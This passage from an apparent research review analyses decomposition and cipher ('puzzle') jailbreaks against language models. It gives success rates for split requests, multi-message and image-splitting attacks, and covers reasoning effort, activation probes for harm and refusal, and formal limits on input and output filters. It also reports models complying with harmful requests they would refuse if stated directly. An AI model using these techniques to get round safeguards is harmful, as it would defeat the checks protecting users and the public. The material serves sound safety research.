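| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-OSS-120B was noticeably safer when the pieces were adjacent. A filter that reacted only to certain words would have treated all three arrangements alike. Perhaps the purpose of the pieces is easier to detect when they are together, or several mildly alarming pieces may have a stronger effect in a row than far apart. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no difference, so the effect is not general. Placing the pieces near the beginning, middle or end of the text made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B.

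In another test, Fu and colleagues replaced the unrelated books with background text on the subject of the request. This raised the average safety ratio by 11 percentage points at 4,000 tokens and by 32 points at 64,000. Relevant background may help a model infer the purpose of the pieces. But it also adds vocabulary from the harmful subject, so the explanation based on wording fits this result equally well.

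### Same meaning, different structure

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) studies the form of requests more generally. It pairs inputs that have the same meaning but different structures, such as one message and several, or one picture and several. A model is safe across a pair if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other. Neither version contains more of the answer, so this approach avoids the main flaw of the comparison by Fu and colleagues.

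The text experiment used a cipher that replaces important words with unrelated ones. For example, a chatbot would receive a key in which "violin" stands for "lemon" and "carpet" for "cake", then a request for a violin carpet recipe. In one version, the user sent the key and the request in a single message. In the other, the user sent the same lines one at a time. The attacks succeeded in 21.0% of cases with one message and 24.1% with several, averaged over models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

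The average difference is small, but some attacks worked in only one of the two structures. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. The large standard errors for this model suggest that these figures come from few attempts. Some attacks would also work in only one structure by chance, because models don't always give the same response to the same prompt.

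The result shows that the same request, in the same words, can get a different response when only its arrangement changes. Alarming words can't explain the difference, because the key listed them openly in both versions. But the difference doesn't show that the model inferred a goal in one case and failed to infer it in the other, since refusal training may just cover single messages better than long exchanges.

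A second experiment put the sensitive phrase of a request into pictures, either with a few letters in each of several pictures or with all the pieces in one. The attacks succeeded in 28.4% of cases with several pictures and 16.4% with one. Both figures include a related colour cipher. The same requests written as ordinary text succeeded in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the model.

| Model | Plain text | One picture | Several pictures |
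|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |

The picture columns in this table leave out the colour cipher and use plain white backgrounds. Splitting the phrase had a large effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, almost none on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the opposite effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because the effect changes direction between models, having to join pieces is not enough by itself to defeat refusal training. Each model seems to have its own gaps, which probably depend on the kinds of input its developer trained it on.

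Broomfield and colleagues counted a response as a success if their judge scored it above zero for harm, so some successes gave little help. The experiment with 15 models used a much stricter standard, so the rates from the two studies are not comparable. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Their treatment of failed reconstruction is more useful. A second judge model decided whether each response showed that the target had decoded the request. In the main text experiment, the success rate among decoded requests was 29.1% with one message and 36.3% with several, compared with 21.0% and 24.1% among all requests. Some of the apparent safety was therefore due to the target failing to decode the cipher.

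The rates for decoded requests are probably too high, though. The judge's instructions give a refusal that mentions the subject of the request as an example of successful decoding, and a refusal with no sign of the subject as an example of failure. If our chatbot works out "lemon cake" and replies only that it can't help, the judge may decide that it never understood. Leaving out such refusals raises the attack's success rate among the requests counted as decoded. Any experiment that measures understanding only from the final answer would have the same problem.

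### How the three premises stand

The first premise is well supported as a claim about behaviour, since all 15 models almost always avoided fulfilling AdvBench requests that a user stated openly with no added text. It is less certain that they were refusing the goals themselves. AdvBench is old and public, its requests are blunt, and developers may have trained on very similar examples. Results from the rewritten requests suggest that a model that refuses an AdvBench request may not refuse the same goal in other words.

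There is also good evidence that models can reconstruct split goals. Three models did so almost perfectly with harmless material, and the others are unlikely to have produced so many on-target responses without combining the pieces. The pieces often contained most of the answer, so these results are better evidence that models can connect supplied facts than that they can solve difficult riddles.

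The third premise has the weakest support, although it is probably true of some models in some cases. GPT-OSS-120B recognised most split requests when no other text was added. In long texts, it could still combine the pieces, yet it fulfilled most of the harmful requests. Neither the absence of alarming words nor a general inability to join the pieces explains this. In *PUZZLED*, some models wrote out the harmful request before carrying it out, though the prompts also included an instruction not to refuse.

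But a model that can recognise a goal may not have done so when it complied. GPT-OSS-120B could have merged the scattered notes at 64,000 tokens without inferring their purpose. Fu and colleagues found that it complied less often at higher reasoning effort, which would make sense if it sometimes answered before inferring the purpose. The comparisons show that models often help with split requests whose goals they refuse when stated, but not how often the models had recognised those goals.

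## Evidence from reasoning effort, reasoning traces and activations

When a model complies with a split request, its answer rarely shows whether it recognised what it was helping with. Researchers have looked for better evidence by letting models reason for longer, reading their written reasoning, and measuring their activations. The results also bear on a dispute about whether better reasoning makes a model easier to exploit or safer.

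### Two views of reasoning

The title of *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) expresses the view that a model must be able to solve a puzzle to be jailbroken by it. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by putting each request through one to six ciphers, with the model's reasoning mode on or off. With reasoning off, the attack worked best with two ciphers. With reasoning on, it worked best with three, succeeding more than 65% of the time. Reasoning seemed to help the model resist the attack only when a single cipher was used. In both modes, the model recovered fewer requests as ciphers were added, which probably explains why the attack eventually stopped working. Difficulty in decoding may also explain the low success rates of encoded requests in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

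On the other view, more reasoning gives a model time to notice the goal. The two views are compatible. Let *r* be the probability that a model reconstructs the goal, and *c* the probability that it then complies. An attack that depends on reconstruction succeeds with probability *r* × *c*, and extra reasoning can raise *r* while lowering *c*. Suppose our chatbot solves the lemon cake riddle 30% of the time and complies in 90% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 27% of the time. With more reasoning, it might solve the riddle 90% of the time and comply in 60% of those cases, which would raise the success rate to 54%. With still more, it might always solve the riddle but comply only 20% of the time, which would lower the success rate to 20%.

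These attacks can succeed even on models without strong reasoning. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt Mousetrap, a multi-step decoding attack, it succeeded in every attempt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which doesn't reason at length before answering. However, that model is vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, since each of the 30 attacks in the study worked on it at least half the time. Strong reasoning also doesn't always protect a model. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) describes an attack that combines encoding with abductive inference (reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation). OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted it better than other models, but the attack still succeeded in 45.77% of cases.

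### Raising the reasoning effort

Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on split requests at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the safety ratios, averaged over the three ways of splitting a request.

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens of added text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

In the long texts, the share of harmful goals that the model fulfilled fell from 88% at low reasoning effort to 37% at high effort. With no added text, nearly all the drop came between low and medium effort. The figures at medium effort match this model's results in the main comparison of stated and split requests, so the gap there depends partly on a setting that users can change.

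At low effort, the model fulfilled 88% of the goals in the long texts, so it must have joined the pieces at least that often. It evidently needed little reasoning to do this, so the extra reasoning probably helped it judge the result. This makes the first view unlikely, at least in this experiment. But the pieces often contained most of the answer, and a harder puzzle might produce the same rise and fall as the stacked ciphers.

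The four-piece version, designed to require the most inference, had the lowest safety ratio at low reasoning effort. Extra effort raised the ratio more for the more demanding versions. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model has to divide a limited amount of reasoning between joining the pieces and recognising the harm.

These results cover only split requests. Without results for directly stated requests at each effort level, it is unclear whether low effort specifically weakens the model's judgement of inferred goals or makes it refuse less often in general. It is also unclear whether high effort made the model refuse more harmless requests.

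There is some reason to suspect that it did. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with their written reasoning switched on and off, using both harmful and harmless prompts. For most prompts, whether the model refused or complied was the same either way. Where it changed, reasoning tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more prompts of both kinds, and Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4 comply with more of both. Reasoning did not make any of the four consistently better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

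*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) similarly reports that switching reasoning on raised Qwen3's share of harmful answers by between 3 and 11 percentage points in all three sizes tested. Fu and colleagues varied effort only on the GPT-OSS models, so their result may be specific to a family of models in which reasoning makes refusal more likely. Switching reasoning on is not the same as asking for more of it, but repeating their experiment on Qwen3 could well show a smaller benefit, or none.

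### OpenAI's study and its critics

The best-known evidence that reasoning makes models safer comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much compute the models used for reasoning. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. At any fixed attack strength, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more.

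More reasoning sometimes helped the attack. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, became more successful with somewhat more, and failed again at high levels. Zaremba and colleagues believe that at the lowest levels the model had too little compute to follow the attacker's pattern. The formula *r* × *c* allows for this rise and fall.

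The researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks, and the models resisted better with more reasoning, even when only the worst tenth of responses counted. Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. But when another model could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level.

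Zaremba and colleagues attribute this last result to ambiguity. The attacking model usually began by removing the harmful purpose from the request, and an answer to what remained might not break any rule. Our chatbot can't deduce that the user wants a lemon cake from a question about how acid affects a sponge, however long it thinks. The pieces of a well-made puzzle, by contrast, together determine the goal, so further reasoning can reveal it. That may be why effort helped against split requests but not against reworded ones, although the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

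Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, extended the work to 12 open models. They cut the reasoning off at a set length or made the model continue. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens made the models better at ignoring instructions planted in documents. The share ignored by Alibaba's QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75%. The models showed no clear gain in refusing openly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

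Training may explain some of these differences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the components of an attack resemble its training data. The evidence comes mostly from manipulated images. Telling a model to ignore text in a picture made attacks much harder if the model had trained extensively on manipulated images, but did not protect a model without that training. If the same holds for puzzle attacks, extra reasoning should help more against notes in ordinary English than against unfamiliar encodings, which fits the results so far.

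The form of the deception may matter too. In *JevBreak* (2026), reasoning made planted commands less effective but raised the success rate of a forged result stated as plain fact from 36.1% to 44.8%. Puzzle clues are also worded as facts rather than commands, though they needn't be false. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that very long reasoning can itself weaken refusal.

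### What the traces contain

To find out why extra effort helped, Fu and colleagues read the reasoning traces of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on split requests in 16,000-token texts. They sorted the failures with a scheme from *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. In some failures, the model joined the pieces without recognising the result as harmful, and in others it complied but added a warning.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of trace | Safe | Harm not recognised | Complied with a warning |
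|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

As reasoning effort rose, the model failed to recognise harm much less often. Cases where it gave a warning but still complied declined more slowly, so their share of failures rose from about one in five at low effort to more than two in five at medium and high effort. More reasoning apparently did more to help the model notice harm than to stop it from helping once it had noticed.

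A model can infer the goal of a request without recognising that it is harmful. The paper prints nine traces, all for one hacking request, with three at each level of effort. At low effort, the model identifies the kind of attack in a few words and immediately plans its answer. Our chatbot would similarly think "they want a lemon cake, so list the steps", without considering the ban. These traces look like self-reasoning exploits, since the model fulfilled almost none of the requests that were stated directly in the main comparison.

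The model fails differently in one medium-effort trace, where it notices that its rules may forbid the answer but argues that an educational description is acceptable. This trace precedes the hacking response that scored 4 and so counted as safe. In the three high-effort traces, the model begins to plan an answer, then considers the rules and refuses.

Fu and colleagues describe this analysis as observational. They varied reasoning effort without directly controlling recognition of harm, so something else that changed alongside recognition may have caused the refusals.

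A trace of 311 characters is about 50 words, which leaves little room to mention harm, so at low effort the model may sometimes recognise harm without writing it down. To test whether recognition matters, experimenters could insert a sentence naming the goal into a low-effort trace, let the model continue, and compare the result with what happens after inserting an unrelated sentence of the same length.

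A trace can also contain what the answer withholds. In the high-effort traces, the model outlines the attack before it refuses. Wu and colleagues found that this risk grows with length when users can see the reasoning. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being forbidden content, the chance that a trace of *L* tokens contains some is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* = 0.0001, this comes to about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk per token isn't constant in real traces, because a model that has decided to refuse may write nothing dangerous afterwards. Still, when Wu and colleagues judged the traces, the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. More reasoning can therefore make the trace more dangerous even as it makes the answer safer.

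### Whether the written reasoning decides anything

Ri and colleagues have evidence that reasoning traces are often misleading when their order of events suggests that a model first planned to help and later switched to refusing. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would refuse, using only its activations at the first token of the reasoning.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The first token's text was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the activations. It became readable only near the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began.

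An early prediction of the outcome doesn't prove that the model decided early, because many of the outcomes can also be guessed from the prompts alone. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the traces short and had the models write several answers from the same beginning. They measured the variation among these answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. This is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first fifth of a trace, the average was already below 0.2, which is about the value when 95% of the answers agree.

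They also looked for places where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. About 74% of these switches came when nearly all the possible answers were already refusals or nearly all were already compliant. In these cases the reasoning read as if the decision were still open, but it had little influence on the outcome.

This seems hard to reconcile with the large effect of effort on split requests. Puzzles may be an exception, because a model may need to join the pieces in writing before it has anything to refuse, but Ri and colleagues did not test puzzle attacks separately. Alternatively, the effort setting may act before the reasoning starts. GPT-OSS models receive the setting as an instruction ahead of the user's message, so "high" might make them more cautious from the first token. Cutting high-effort traces short at different points and sampling answers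 from each would help distinguish these explanations.

Traces may also become less informative with newer models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a goal's absence from the trace is weak evidence that the model never inferred it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Activations could show information that a reasoning trace leaves out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how probes began as a way to find out what information a network contains and how developers now also use them for monitoring. The important question for puzzle attacks is whether a model represents the goal as harmful even when it complies.

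That is at least possible, because the network represents harmfulness and refusal partly separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations after the markers that close the user's turn cluster by whether the model will refuse. The researchers then altered activations along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In a task designed to tell the two apart, these changes had opposite effects on behaviour, which is evidence that the model uses the two kinds of information differently.

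*HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, they diverge most in the late layers. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the signal for harm is present.

Kwon found such a case with an attack in which the user supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Under this attack, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests, having refused them all before. The model still represented these requests as harmful. A probe for harm gave them an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for requests the model refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones.

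The requests in that experiment were openly harmful, so the model did not have to infer anything. The result shows that a model can represent harm and still comply, but it does not show that this happens in a puzzle attack.

### What a probe detects

A probe for harm may also be measuring something narrower than harm. Kwon's probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but unsafe requests phrased differently averaged only 0.49. Training it on a wider mixture made it more sensitive but raised its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%. Splitting a request changes its phrasing drastically, so a low score could mean either that the model did not recognize the harm or that the probe did not detect it.

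*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each of the 12 models tested, including some whose refusal training had been undone. A hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to find it. But different ways of reading the activations at the same layer gave nearly perpendicular directions, so none of them can be the model's only representation of harm.

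*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) could distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in the hidden layers of several models, but they don't conclude that the layers with the clearest separation cause the jailbreak.

### Activations during puzzle attacks

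Hardly anyone has studied activations during a puzzle attack. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged most Puzzler prompts, but the long, alarming clues could have triggered it even if the model never reconstructed the request. There appears to be no published study of whether a model represents a goal as harmful when it infers that goal from individually harmless pieces.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) predicts that when a prompt conceals its intent, the signal for harm will build up gradually from layer to layer as the network works out the meaning. As support, the paper reports that across 500 randomly chosen prompts, the average signal rose with depth for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. This is consistent with the prediction, but the prompts were a general mixture rather than puzzles.

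Experiments that change the network provide stronger evidence of cause. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed selected weights from two Qwen2.5 models and gave them encoded harmful requests. The share of clearly harmful responses fell from 20.9% to 2.0% on the 14B model and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the 32B model. The models apparently rely on much the same weights to produce harmful content whether or not they must first decode the request. However, a cipher still contains the whole request, so the result may not apply to puzzles that split it into clues. The drop would also be weaker evidence if removing the weights had made the models worse at decoding.

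To test properly whether a model infers the harmful goal, researchers could train a probe on requests stated outright and apply it to split ones. As a control, they would need harmless split requests with equally alarming words, such as notes on a lemon-scented floor polish for the chatbot that must not discuss lemon cake. If the signal for harm appeared only once the model had read the last necessary piece, that would be good evidence that the model had inferred the goal rather than reacted to single words. They could then strengthen or weaken the signal and see whether refusals changed. If strengthening it made the model refuse, the model had probably failed to recognise the harm originally. If the signal was already strong and strengthening it made no difference, the model had more likely recognised the harm without acting on it.

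## Formal results on what a safeguard can judge

Several teams have proved mathematical limits on what filters can do. Unlike experimental results, which may not hold for the next model, these proofs cover every system that meets their assumptions, including systems that nobody has built yet. How much they matter for a real chatbot depends on those assumptions, and most of the proofs concern disguised answers or scattered conversations, not riddles.

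### Predicting what a program will do

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) treat a filter as a function that passes a text unchanged if it belongs to a set *P* of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The developer can define *P* by wording or by meaning. A simple search can enforce a rule about wording, such as "No message may contain the words 'lemon cake'." Most safety rules are about meaning, like the rule "No message may tell anyone how to make a lemon cake."

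Some rules about meaning concern what a computer program does when it runs, such as a rule against malware. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly determine whether it would print a lemon cake recipe. For any program *Q*, someone could write a new program that runs *Q* with its output switched off and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe only if *Q* finishes, so the checker would reveal whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish, and then did the opposite.

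Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can read a program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. Glukhov and colleagues point out that acting as malware is such a property, so no filter can enforce a ban on malware without ever making a mistake.

The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A program with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*n* different states. If it is still running after 2^*n* steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever, so a checker could in principle determine whether it halts by running it that long. But with only 300 bits, that could take about 10^90 steps, which is far too many to run in practice.

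Rice's theorem also allows a cautious checker that passes only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) examines more generally which rules a filter can enforce exactly, and treats the result on programs as covering one class of rules. It also considers what happens when some of what a filter blocks is needed for safety. For example, a filter that blocks all code it can't verify might block a tool for removing malware.

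The lemon cake riddle is still decidable, because it is a short text that the chatbot answers after a limited number of steps. A filter that carried out the same steps would reach the same answer. The theorem is more relevant to prompts that contain a program for the model to carry out. Glukhov and colleagues argue that only running the model can show what such a prompt produces, but the provider runs the model anyway and can check the output before releasing it.

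### Filters that read only the answer

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result for texts of limited length, about a filter that reads the model's answer but not the prompt. Its two main assumptions are that a forbidden text stays forbidden when the model writes it in code, as long as the user can decode it, and that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes.

Suppose the filter permits the sentence "Bring an umbrella on Tuesday" and forbids the lemon cake recipe. Some reversible code turns the recipe into that sentence, and the user may know the code. The filter receives only the sentence, so it can't distinguish honest weather advice from a disguised recipe. Since it must block disguised recipes, it has to block the sentence. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to either forbid everything or permit everything.

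The user would already need the recipe to describe the code in this proof, because the code turns that specific recipe into a specific sentence. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a code that works for someone who doesn't already know the answer, such as a cipher. A cipher's output usually looks like gibberish, so a filter could block unreadable text, though this would inconvenience people with a legitimate interest in ciphers.

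The proof also shows only that no filter can be guaranteed to judge correctly, and a filter can be useful without that guarantee. Nearly every sentence about an umbrella really is about an umbrella, so a filter that passes such sentences will nearly always be right.

The assumption that a model can apply any code was generous in 2023, since models made many mistakes even in arithmetic. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the argument, added an example in which GPT-4 Turbo gave encoded unsafe answers that other models did not recognise as harmful. The assumption has since become more realistic, because newer models lose less accuracy when they work in ciphers.

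The proof no longer works if the filter also reads the prompt. The user normally has to explain the code in the prompt, so a filter that reads both texts can decode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their result doesn't cover such filters, although predicting what programs do remains difficult. This is a theoretical reason to expect more from exchange classifiers than from separate input and output filters.

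In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, a filter that reads both texts can still fail, even with more computing power than the model. In their construction, working out whether an answer is harmful takes far longer than the filter can run. They compare this to a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The harm may become clear only once someone carries out the plan. A lemon cake recipe is much easier to judge because its purpose is clear to anyone who reads it.

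Most puzzle attacks disguise only the request, so an output filter can still catch the answer, which is in plain text. These proofs about output filters therefore apply mainly to attacks that also make the model encode its answer, as the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 did.

One type of filter avoids the all-or-nothing result, but it removes most of what makes a chatbot useful. The developer approves a set of answer templates in advance, and the model can only choose among them. Glukhov and colleagues give examples for an email assistant, such as a notice that a certain person has requested a meeting on a certain date. People can check every template, and a recipe in cipher would almost never match one.

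### Permitted answers that add up

Even a list of approved answers can't prevent people from combining them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt attack, and it is the same idea as a decomposition attack. They write a forbidden text as

*w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}),

where the *e*ᵢ are permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter that judges each piece in its own conversation has no access to *S* or to the other pieces. The prompts can be as innocent as the answers, so reading both doesn't help. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with an early version of the idea, in which several robots each perform a task that seems innocent and together poison someone.

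Glukhov and colleagues argue that every forbidden text can be split into permitted pieces, because a useful model must at least be allowed to produce single letters, and every text consists of letters. This proves very little about risk. A user who arranges letters into a lemon cake recipe has written the recipe without help. They acknowledge that the attacker has to know the structure, which for letters means knowing the text. Smaller pieces require the attacker to contribute more. Mosaic prompts are a threat only when the pieces contain knowledge that the attacker lacks, so the experiments on separate questions need a measure of uplift.

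In the most extreme case, the filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A model could still reveal an entire hidden text by answering one yes-or-no question about each bit. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character recipe would take 8,000 questions. The user does learn something new here, because the model chooses each answer. But the questions would have to refer to the forbidden text, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this attack depends on weak input filtering.

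A provider with a fixed list of approved answers could try to check every combination in advance, but 100 answers form over 75 million possible sets of five. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, where engineers often can't detect every attack and instead control who may use which tools and data.

### What it costs to limit leaks

A provider could also limit how much the answers reveal in total. In later work on split questions, Glukhov and colleagues used their measure of leakage to define such a limit. A mechanism meets the limit *ε* if one answer leaks at most *ε* on average, whatever the attacker asks and whichever of a specified range of starting beliefs the attacker holds. For *k* questions in separate conversations, the total leakage is at most *kε* plus a term for the dependence between the answers. This term is zero if,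 for example, the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

They illustrate the idea with a mechanism adapted from a survey technique that protects respondents' privacy. It returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a safe reply with no information, such as an empty text. The probability is

*t* = min(*ε* / *L*, 1),

where *L* is the most that a single unprotected answer could leak on average.

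Suppose *L* is 1.0, slightly more than the leakage when an attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from 0.25 to 0.80. Suppose also that the dependence term is zero and the provider wants to keep the total at most 0.2. If each user may ask only one question, *ε* can be 0.2, so the model answers one time in five. If each user may ask ten, *ε* has to be 0.02, so the model answers one time in fifty. An honest user whose questions go through the same mechanism then gets only 2% of the usual benefit.

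Random silence is a crude safeguard, and a provider could do better by withholding particular answers. But Glukhov and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what an honest user can learn under any mechanism that meets *ε*. The user can learn more than *ε* only to the extent that their subject differs from the attacker's, or that the answer makes the attacker more confident in a harmless conclusion. A pastry student who asks how acid affects a batter wants much the same knowledge as someone assembling a lemon cake recipe, so protecting that knowledge also keeps much of it from the student. The limit barely restricts someone who asks how to mend a bicycle.

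The trade-off is convincing, but nobody can calculate its size from these formulas. To set *t*, a provider would have to know the most revealing question anyone could ask and how much the answer would reveal to every attacker the guarantee covers. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so with *t* at 0.02, one in fifty attackers who ask the most revealing question could still receive the complete answer.

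### A bound on combined answers

Liao and colleagues asked a different question about separate answers: how does the risk from combining them depend on how well the model has learned its training data? Their main theorem is

|*R* − *R*∗| ≤ √(½ ΣΔᵢ),

where the sum runs over the questions *i* = 1 to *k*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | Probability that the deployed model's answers, once combined, give a forbidden result |
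| *R*∗ | The same probability if the answers came from the reference distribution, the pattern of answers implied by the training data |
| *k* | Number of questions, each asked in a separate session |
| Δᵢ | Excess loss on question *i*: how much worse the model predicts reference answers than the reference distribution itself does |

The probabilities and losses are averages over the questions an attacker might ask, and the answers are combined in the same way for *R* and *R*∗. A model with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited data of the same kind, would have no excess loss, and its *R* would equal *R*∗.

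The proof has four main steps. Excess loss is equivalent to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Because the sessions are separate, the divergences for the *k* answers add up. Combining the answers into one text can't increase the total, since processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence *D* differ by at most √(*D*/2) in the probability they assign to any event, including a forbidden result.

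For five questions with an excess loss of 0.01 each, the bound is √(½ × 5 × 0.01) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158. If a better model has an excess loss of 0.001 on each question, the bound falls to √0.0025 = 0.05. If *R*∗ is 0.30, the risk from the weaker model must lie between about 0.14 and 0.46, and the risk from the better model between 0.25 and 0.35.

The theorem shows only that a model that imitates its training data more closely will also come closer to the risk implied by those data. Liao and colleagues themselves say that this doesn't prove that risk grows with scale. In the example, the risk could rise from 0.20 to 0.30 as the model improves, or fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and both changes would satisfy the bound. If the training data don't support a forbidden result, *R*∗ is zero, and the better model has a lower maximum risk (0.05 instead of 0.158).

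The excess losses in the example are also unrealistically small, because Δᵢ covers a whole answer rather than a single token. A 50-token answer with an excess loss of 0.01 per token has a total excess loss of 0.5. Five such answers add up to 2.5, which gives a bound of about 1.12. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the losses add up to 2 or more. Nobody can calculate the true figure for a commercial chatbot, because that requires knowing the reference distribution.

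Refusal training makes the bound even harder to apply because it moves a chatbot away from the answers it would learn from its training data. If the chatbot often refuses a question that is answered in the data, its excess loss on that question can be large, which loosens the bound. This fits the experiment by Liao and colleagues, in which the model that refused most often gave the attacker relatively little to combine.

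Liao and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the risk. If the combined answers produce one particular forbidden text with probability *p*, the total risk is at least *p*. If ℓ is the loss on that text, averaged over the attacker's possible sets of questions, the risk is at least e^(−ℓ). A lower loss guarantees a higher minimum risk, but the minimum is usually tiny. With a loss of 2 per token, a text of 100 tokens has ℓ = 200, which guarantees a risk of only about 10^−87. The experiment with tiny language models reported loss per token, so its results show a trend but don't establish a meaningful minimum.

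### When the evidence is in the prompt

A safeguard has better prospects of judging a puzzle attack. If the pieces satisfy global sufficiency, the prompt determines the request. When the target model solves the puzzle, its success shows that a system with its knowledge and computing power can do so. A judge model of the same ability could read the same prompt, repeat the inference and compare the result with the rules. The proofs about mosaic prompts and combined answers don't rule this out, because the judge has all the information it needs.

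That assurance doesn't extend to a much weaker judge. Ball and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an input filter that runs much faster than the model can't always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof hides a request behind a calculation that the model has time to complete but the filter doesn't. This is a puzzle attack in its purest form, since the whole request is in the prompt but the filter can't reconstruct it in time.

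The model in this proof is artificial, because it is designed to find hidden requests of exactly this kind. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter ought to work for every model, including those whose internals outsiders can't inspect. That is a good reason to doubt any guarantee based on a small filter, but it doesn't show how often such a filter would miss an ordinary riddle. Ball and colleagues also conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem doesn't support a rule that general, since a small filter might catch most attacks and pass the difficult prompts to a stronger one.

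*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, mentions another problem, which is that a judge as capable as the chatbot would have to be aligned too. If the chatbot infers the lemon cake and fails to apply the ban, a copy of it acting as the judge might fail in the same way. The judge's task would be easier, though, because it would only have to decide whether the text breaks a rule, without also helping the user.

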